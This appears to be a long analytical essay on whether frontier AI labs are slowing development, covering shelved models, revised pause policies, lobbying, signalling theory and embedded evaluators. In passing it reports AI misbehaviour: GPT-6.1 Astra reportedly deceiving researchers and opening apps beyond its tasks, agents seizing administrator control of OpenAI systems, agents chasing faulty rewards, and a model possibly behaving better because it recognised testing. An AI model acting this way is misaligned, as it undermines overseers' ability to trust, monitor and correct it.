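| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | To hold back models until it had reduced their risks | An October launch | A disobedient agent is a poor product |
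| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | None that required this delay | At least six weeks | It already had a stronger model in-house |
| OpenAI closes its Superalignment team, May 2024 | A fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023 | Leading researchers and some trust | A boardroom conflict |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | To pause if its safeguards fell behind | Some trust | It doubted that one company could meet the old rules |
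| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report, March 2025 | Reports on major new models | Criticism from legislators | It called the release experimental |
| xAI misses the deadline for its safety framework, May 2025 | A revised version within three months | Criticism | It was a new company with few safety staff |
| OpenAI opposes state bills that require audits, 2024–2026 | Altman had asked Congress for independent audits | Some political goodwill | It preferred a single federal rule |

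### OpenAI's summer slowdown

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In hacking, Critical means roughly that a model given only a general goal can invent and carry out attacks on well-defended targets.

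On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would therefore slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the summer's disruptions to the company's work. Straight after the July attack, the company had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage after pretraining, in which a model attempts tasks and is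 rewarded for doing them well. The largest such run was still on hold, and many other jobs had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to previously unmonitored training and tests. It estimated that the extra checks used about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitored. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, the company expects them to stop the activity.

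OpenAI slowed its own research here to keep a written promise. But it would have had to take some of these steps anyway, because agents had gained administrator control over part of its systems, and any business would isolate computers that an intruder had reached. Astra is a clearer example of caution, because that model had not attacked anyone and OpenAI restricted it based on preliminary tests.

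The restrictions did not delay GPT-6 Astra for long. OpenAI released it on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. On 28 August, OpenAI had also begun training a significantly stronger model, ten days after saying that its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold. That run could still have been on hold, because training a new model starts with pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. But anyone who heard only about the pause would have thought OpenAI had slowed down more than it had.

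### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had been planning an October launch and expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

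This decision bears directly on loss of control because the fault was in the model's own behaviour rather than in how criminals might use it. It also counts against Adam Gleave's complaint that companies never find their own models too risky, since OpenAI failed the model on its own test and gave up a launch.

The company had commercial reasons too. Few businesses want an agent that opens their apps without permission, and a second public incident so soon after July would have been expensive. The loss was also temporary. OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. That is plausible given what happened to GPT-6.1. But a reader would need the pass mark and the test results for both GPT-6.1 and Astra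 to know how much OpenAI had fixed.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back partly because it feared setting off a race. Anthropic may have lost the consumer market because of the delay, which would make it one of the most expensive acts of caution by any lab. But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so the potential loss looked much smaller when Anthropic decided to wait.

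At that time some people in AI safety believed that Anthropic had promised never to push the frontier forward. One early investor, Dustin Moskovitz, got the impression from talks with Amodei that no launch would "meaningfully advance the frontier". Anthropic never firmly committed to this in public, and others remembered its staff saying only that it would stay at the frontier. By late 2026 it had some of the strongest models in the world. Whether it broke a promise depends on what was said in private conversations.

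The delay in November 2026 is better documented. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a gap of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to steal. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

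Six weeks would be a third of a four-and-a-half-month lead, so he has a point. But Anthropic had an unreleased model stronger than anything it was selling, which would make it easier to accept a late start on the next one. Outsiders had also never seen the original schedule. The staff transfers are perhaps more convincing evidence, because researchers who spend months on safety cannot work on capabilities during that time.

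Amodei claims that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what its mission required. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it sets the company back in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

### A fifth of the computing power

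In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by company co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to use over four years. Ten months later both men had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power, even though it had never come close to using the promised fifth. Leike wrote publicly that his group had at times been "struggling for compute".

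OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. This was less than it sounded because the amount would not grow with the company's supply. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date, it would have owed the team 20 units, or 5 a year. If its supply had then grown to 500 units a year by the end of the period, the team's 5 units would have been 1% of it. The reports suggest that the team did not receive even the promised amount.

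Sutskever had also voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The attempt failed within days, and after that the team had little protection at the top of the company. So competition for chips may not be the whole explanation. The lapse is still a bad precedent, because OpenAI had made a specific public promise and outsiders learned that it had lapsed only when people left and talked to reporters. The monitoring rules of August 2026 may hold up better because they are tied to the models themselves, so OpenAI cannot run the training without also running the checks.

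### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has rewritten the central promise of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet those requirements. It expected to loosen these restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

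The October 2024 version still required a pause in some circumstances but widened the exception, so that an ordinary competitor could trigger it rather than only something like a rogue state. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

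In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing suggests that the launch date influenced the decision, although Anthropic could reasonably argue that few companies can stop a determined employee with the right access.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not. TIME reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy also added regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals.

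Each of the main revisions made a pause depend more on what rivals did. Labs behave the same way in the middle range of the two-lab example, where each does best by copying the other. Anthropic argues that the stricter levels demanded security that no company could achieve without government help, and that rewriting an unrealistic promise is more honest than quietly breaking it. Both points are fair. But the 2023 promise was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold when keeping it required a large sacrifice, and Anthropic removed it before that happened. These revisions are the best evidence in the labs' published documents that racing changes what a careful lab will commit to.

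Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic chose to delay a training run. A voluntary delay still gives researchers more time for safety work, but nobody can count on the company to delay again.

### Exits that depend on other labs

Other labs have written similar exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind says in its framework that whether it adopts the rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta promises in its February 2025 framework to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold, but a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A Meta model would therefore not reach the threshold if a competitor's model could already do the same harm.

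Each clause makes sense on its own, because a lab protects few people by holding back a capability anyone can get elsewhere. But together the clauses let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. For example, if xAI released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could relax its rules in response, and Anthropic could then cite both competitors to justify relaxing its own.

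All five frontier labs made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the following February, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a revised version within three months, but missed that date and published its framework in August 2025. It had launched Grok 4 in July without publishing any safety tests, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic, a competitor, called "reckless". xAI published a safety document for the model the following month.

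Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month.

In 2023, Google and other labs agreed to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. It called the early release experimental, but anyone could use it. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. Competition doesn't explain such lapses well, because a company that has already run the tests needs only a few days of someone's time to publish the results.

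Competition explains the shrinking time for testing much better. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that in May 2024 the company completed the main safety tests of GPT-4o in a single week to meet a launch date, and invited staff to the launch party before the tests had finished. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers now had only days to assess new models. OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation does save time, and a small update needs less testing than a new generation. But automation would not explain why OpenAI planned the launch party before it had the test results, and that puts the company close to the position of Larkfield's board.

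A delayed release doesn't prove that a lab is being cautious. In 2025 Meta delayed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to make it good enough. If Meta had said the delay was for safety, outsiders would have found that hard to disprove.

### Lobbying against audits

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models and require independent audits. The next year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing in a letter that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the bill, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its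 costs. Musk supported it. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The preference for a federal law is reasonable, since fifty sets of rules would be a burden, but no federal audit law followed. In 2026 OpenAI was again fighting audit proposals in several states, according to Alex Bores, the New York legislator. Bores has a stake in the dispute, because a political group called Leading the Future announced in late 2025 that it would spend against his campaign for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the group millions of dollars of their own money, and OpenAI has said that it does not direct the group. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours AI regulation.

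In September 2026 OpenAI promised to push for international standards that would define when labs must hold back or halt their work, even if that slowed progress. That month it also signed the White House accord, which includes audits but no penalties. OpenAI seems much more comfortable with outside scrutiny when it can choose the terms than when a state can impose them.

### Promises about money

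OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The charter suggested that the trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By late 2026 several labs might have met that description, yet OpenAI was still competing. The charter left OpenAI to judge how close and how safety-conscious a rival was, so it can reply that no rival has qualified.

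The company had also capped its investors' profits in 2019 so that money would not override the mission, but it removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to the reorganisation on the condition that directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint most of its board.

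Both companies plan to sell shares to the public, which will test these arrangements. A delay like Anthropic's in November would be harder to explain to thousands of shareholders than to a few investors who knew the company's purpose when they invested. As of early December, neither board had faced a falling share price after holding back a model.

### Whether anything slowed after September 2026

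When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he warned that "progress will still seem fast", so rapid progress since then doesn't prove that labs ignored him. But the releases did come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, on 28 October, less than seven weeks after Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's call. It scored nine points above its predecessor. Google initially opened Carbon only to selected users, but that didn't limit how fast it could build the next model.

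Counting releases can mislead, since four small updates may contain less progress than one large one. Two labs have now published internal figures. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included the same kind of figures for Anthropic.

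Kaplan's data also include three models that Anthropic has not released. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, lists the numbers. The capability index in the table, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI.

| Anthropic model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
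| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Three internal models are too few to show whether progress slowed after September. The index rose 6 points from August to September and 4.5 points from September to November, which looks like a slowdown. But the data give only the month of each model, so the first two could be almost two months apart and the last two little more than one. In that case, progress sped up from about 3 points a month to more than 4.

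The November model scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly available Claude. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's delay cannot have affected the November model, because the delay applies to a model whose pretraining begins in January.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that its loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a gap of about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate. That rate is uncertain. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape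 of the curve comes from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. METR also found that OpenAI's scores on the capability index had not sped up as much.

Public evidence through early December shows specific delays at OpenAI and Anthropic but no general slowdown. No comparable internal figures are available for Google, Meta or xAI.

### Disagreement over what to limit

Pachocki wants labs to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, and to cross each one only once they can better understand and monitor their models. Altman called Pachocki's article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Kaplan shares the aim and writes that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit.

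One reason is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on the capability index. Its o3 model had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149 because it had learned to reason through problems. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Labs could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss would be infinite if the test contained a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

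Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier. If one reward among thousands is faulty, intense training can teach the model to chase scores, much as OpenAI's agents did in July. He offers early evidence that stronger pretraining helps alignment. In Anthropic's automated audit of four recent Claude models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This finding would suit a company that wants to keep building bigger models. Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may explain its better behaviour.

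Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would still welcome Pachocki's limit as a start, but they worry more about progress that builds up unused. Suppose a lab normally gains 4 points a month on some index, and a limit stops those gains for six months while its researchers keep finding improvements. When the limit ends, the lab could gain up to 24 points in one training run. The six months would still have been useful for safety work, but people would then face the whole jump at once.

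### The slower path that nobody sees

Altman defined pacing as development "slower than it otherwise could be". Checking whether a lab has done that requires knowing how fast it could have gone.

Suppose a lab took 20 weeks to build its last model. AI tools would now let it build the next one in 12, but it spends four extra weeks on safety and finishes in 16. Outsiders see that the new model took four weeks less than the last one and conclude that the lab is racing. The lab replies that it took a third longer than it needed to. Both are right, but only the lab knows that it could have finished in 12 weeks. A lab that did no extra safety work and needed all 16 weeks could falsely claim the same thing.

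Release dates are also a poor guide to what a lab is using. Kaplan confirmed that the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic has deployed inside the company. A lab can delay a launch and keep its research moving, because an unreleased model can still write code and run experiments for its successor.

Outsiders also can't infer much from the size of a training run. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which is the threshold in the California and New York laws on frontier AI. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that, given this wording, the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. But Kaplan expects that a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding the threshold in any single run, because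 better methods now account for so much of the progress. Since June, Anthropic has wanted the threshold lowered to 10<sup>25</sup>, which would bring more of its own models under the rules.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents and how a lab divides its computing power. The division of computing power could reveal a slowdown most directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) illustrate this with an imaginary lab that cuts capability research from 66% to 20% of its computing power. They warn that a lab could disguise some of that research as other work, and that simple record-keeping would not catch it. With stricter auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6% of computing power. Such an audit could have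 shown whether OpenAI's pause in August moved computing power away from capability research or only from one capability project to another.

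## When a warning from a racing lab should be believed

Outsiders can't yet see how a lab divides its computing power, so they have to judge it mostly by what its people say and what the company gives up. Economists have studied both kinds of evidence since the 1970s, in settings such as hiring and expert advice, and psychologists have tested how audiences respond to them.

### Words that cost nothing

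Economists use "cheap talk" for a message that is free to send and that the listener can't check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a message can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing.

In a simple version of their model, an expert knows how bad a danger is on a scale from 0 to 1, and every level is equally likely. The listener wants a response that matches the danger, but the expert wants one that is 0.1 stronger. If the listener believed exact figures, the expert would exaggerate them, the listener would learn to discount them, and the expert would exaggerate more. The expert can be believed only about something vaguer, whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The listener then responds at the middle of the reported range, with 0.65 or 0.15. An expert who sees a danger of exactly 0.3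 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.65 and 0.15, and at every other level the expert does better by telling the truth. If the expert wanted a response at least 0.25 stronger than the listener did, no message would be informative.

How much a warning tells the listener also depends on the direction of the expert's bias. This expert warns about anything above 0.3, so the warning covers most of the scale, while a reassurance is fairly precise. An expert who wanted a weaker response than the listener did would warn only above 0.7, and that warning would be more precise. People disagree about which way the labs are biased. David Sacks thinks Anthropic wants stricter rules than the country needs, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the labs routinely play down the danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a lab's warnings deserve more weight than its reassurances.

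In the model, people lie whenever they gain by it, which is too cynical. For *Deception* (2005), Uri Gneezy paired students and had one, who knew which of two options would pay the other more, send a message about it. When a lie would gain the sender $1, 36% lied if it would cost the partner $1, and 17% if it would cost the partner $10. When the gain and the loss were both $10, 52% lied. About 78% of the partners followed the advice. Many people therefore give up some money to tell the truth, but fewer do so as the gain from lying grows, and a frontier lab has billions at stake.

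### Signals that cost something

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an expensive act can reveal what words can't. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 but costs a more productive worker, who finds studying easier, only 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units therefore raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for a more productive worker, who spends 0.75, but not for a less productive one, who would have to spend 1.5. Employers can then identify the more productive workers by their education, even if it has taught them nothing.

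A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would lose too much by doing it. A large loss is not enough, because an act that hurts everyone equally doesn't distinguish the sincere from the insincere. A lab that delays a release for a month loses the same revenue whether or not its leaders fear the model. But leaders who fear it also value the lower risk of disaster, so the delay hurts them less overall. An essay about the danger requires little sacrifice from either kind of leader.

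### How audiences judge speakers

Most people apply something like this theory without having read it. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read a newspaper interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts more power or less. The criminal changed few minds when he argued for less, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that readers thought a politician's speech against pollution was more sincere, and were more persuaded by it, if he had given it to supporters of business rather than to environmentalists.

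The same thing happens outside laboratory experiments. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight (2011) found that in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, endorsements of the Democrat moved fewer voters when they came from left-leaning newspapers than from neutral or right-leaning ones. The same was true of Republican endorsements from right-leaning papers, compared with those from neutral or left-leaning ones.

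This rule is harder to apply to a lab because people disagree about whether a warning serves its interests. People who think fear sells AI will see the warning as advertising, while those who expect fear to bring regulation will see it as an admission against the lab's interests.

Audiences also look at whether speakers follow their own advice. Jillian Jordan and colleagues ran five studies for *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), in which people judged characters in short stories. Characters who condemned a bad act seemed less likely to commit it than characters who directly claimed to behave well. Participants judged characters who secretly did what they had condemned more harshly than those who had only lied about their own behaviour. But they did not think badly of characters who condemned an act and admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not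 help. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people dislike hypocrites more for falsely signalling that they behave well than for being inconsistent.

On this account, the labs should lose little credibility by building what they warn about, because they do it openly. Evan Hubinger, for example, says publicly both that AI could kill everyone and that he works on it at Anthropic. But the suggestion that a company which worries so much must be unusually careful could count as a false signal. If the company then cuts corners, people have reason to feel misled.

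Climate researchers have the same problem. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) ran two large online surveys in which a researcher advised people to fly less, save energy at home or use public transport. They randomly varied how much energy the researcher used. A large carbon footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility and made readers less willing to follow the advice, including readers who already thought climate change was important. In 2019 the same team found that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies the speaker recommended. Speakers who had since cut their footprint recovered most of their credibility.

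A climate researcher's flights are no reason to doubt the science, because they don't affect how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. AI is a little different because labs know things about their models that they don't publish, whereas anyone can check climate data. If the people with the best information keep building, they may privately think the risk is tolerable. They may also be trapped in a race, in which case their conduct shows much less about what they believe.

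### How much a warning should change your mind

Suppose, purely for illustration, that you are 50% sure a lab's leaders see grave danger in their work. Suppose also that leaders who see it issue a public warning 80% of the time, and leaders who don't see it do so 40% of the time, perhaps for publicity. Out of 100 such labs, 40 would warn sincerely and 20 insincerely, so a warning should raise your estimate to 40 in 60, or about 67%.

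Suppose that the leaders of 50 out of 100 labs see grave danger, and that they delay a profitable release 50% of the time, while other leaders do so 10% of the time. Then 25 labs delay because their leaders are worried and 5 for some other reason, so a delay raises your estimate that a lab's leaders see grave danger from 50% to 83%.

The table also shows what you should conclude when a lab does not warn or does not delay. The last two rows assume that labs with the same beliefs are equally likely to delay whether or not they warn.

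| What the lab does | Probability if it sees grave danger | Probability if it doesn't | Your new estimate that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Doesn't warn | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Delays a release | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Doesn't delay | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Warns and delays | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Warns but doesn't delay | 40% | 36% | 53% |

A lab that warns and then releases on schedule leaves you almost where you started.

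Much of the argument about the labs concerns the third column. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, dismissed the September call for a slowdown as "self-serving" and said danger warnings work as hype before companies sell shares, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). If he is right, labs that see no danger warn just as often as those that do, and a warning should leave your estimate at 50%. Delays can lose their value as evidence in the same way. If labs that see no danger delay 40% of the time because their models aren't ready to sell, a delay raises your estimate only to 56%.

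### Sincere, accurate and fit to act

These estimates are of what a lab believes, and a sincere lab can be wrong about the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the danger is real 60% of the time when a lab sees it and 30% of the time when it doesn't. The delay that raises your estimate of the lab's belief from 50% to 83% then raises your estimate of the danger only from 45% to 55%. A larger sacrifice wouldn't help much, so to learn more you would have to look at the evidence behind the belief, such as test results and incident reports.

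Even a sincere and accurate warning doesn't show that the person who gives it should manage the danger. A driver who admits he is drunk is telling the truth, but his passengers still shouldn't let him drive. Whether a lab will act on its warnings depends on its record, its incentives and who can overrule it. Critics sometimes wrongly conclude from a lab's conduct that its warning is false, for instance when they argue that AI can't be dangerous because Anthropic keeps building it. The labs' defenders can make the opposite mistake and treat a moving essay about the danger as evidence that a lab can manage it.

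### The petition

"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories on 28 July 2026, the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A copy of the public list from that day shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones (24% of the total). The count had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about it in early August, and 1,376 when an opinion piece in Deseret News did.

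The petition asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and institutional "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to use that option yet or promise to do anything themselves. The Deseret writer overstated the petition by describing it as a request to slow AI down until people can control it.

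Most of them had little to lose by signing. Anthropic publicly endorsed the petition, and Amodei and several other co-founders signed it. OpenAI said in a statement that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Altman told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the boss has also signed. A real slowdown could reduce the value of that employee's shares, but the petition alone could not cause one.

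The Deseret writer takes the anonymous signatures as a hint that the message was unwelcome. The government or some managers may not have welcomed it, but that is hard to reconcile with the companies' public support. People also hide their names for other reasons, such as fear of harassment. Someone who signs anonymously risks almost nothing, so the signature reveals less about them than a named one would.

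The comments are better evidence. Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories left one, and some are hard to read as marketing. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who signed by name as an Anthropic employee, wrote that nobody yet knows how to keep such systems under human control and called what the industry is doing "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Grace Atwood, who also signed by name as an Anthropic employee, complained that safety gets a moment of well-meant attention "before it's right back to the race again".

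The petition was probably more useful to the labs' own staff than to sceptical outsiders. Labs race partly because each expects the others to carry on regardless. After 28 July, an employee of one lab could see that hundreds of named people at the others, including Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026), wanted a way to slow down together. Knowing this can help people coordinate even if nobody gave anything up by signing.

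### Resignations

People who resign usually give up much more than people who sign a statement. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, and Engels turned down offers from two labs before he joined a nonprofit. People do resign for other reasons and find a noble explanation afterwards, but few highly paid researchers would give up a fortune for publicity.

Suppose, as another invented example, that each year 1% of the employees who see grave danger resign with a public warning, and 0.1% of those who don't see it do the same. If you started out 50% sure that a particular employee saw grave danger, such a resignation would make you 91% sure. If the employee stayed, your estimate would fall only to 49.8%, because nearly everyone stays whatever they believe. The thousands of people who haven't resigned are therefore very weak evidence that the labs are safe.

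The clearest case is Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI said after the report that it would not take back anyone's vested shares, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused. His decision was therefore about as strong a signal of sincerity as an employee can give. Because OpenAI had in effect been paying former employees not to criticise it, their silence before that month is not evidence that they had no concerns.

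### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Amodei's September commitment to embedded evaluators could let outsiders check a lab directly, which petitions and resignations can't do. An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a lab. Under Amodei's plan, these evaluators would check safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how a company trains its models. He called on governments to require the same of other labs.

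METR's team started work in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, says the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

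The evaluators' main power is to publish what they find. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but can require cuts in categories it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the labs. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, has a closer relationship with the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the firm's work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion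 over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that the money ought to come from a shared pool or from governments, but neither source exists yet. This admission is easy to believe because it makes Anthropic look worse, but Accenture still has a reason to please an important supplier.

No law requires any of this, so Anthropic can end it. The White House accord it signed in September includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators but has no penalties. Anthropic has withdrawn a voluntary commitment before, when it dropped its promise to pause in February. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* called that a "striking change".

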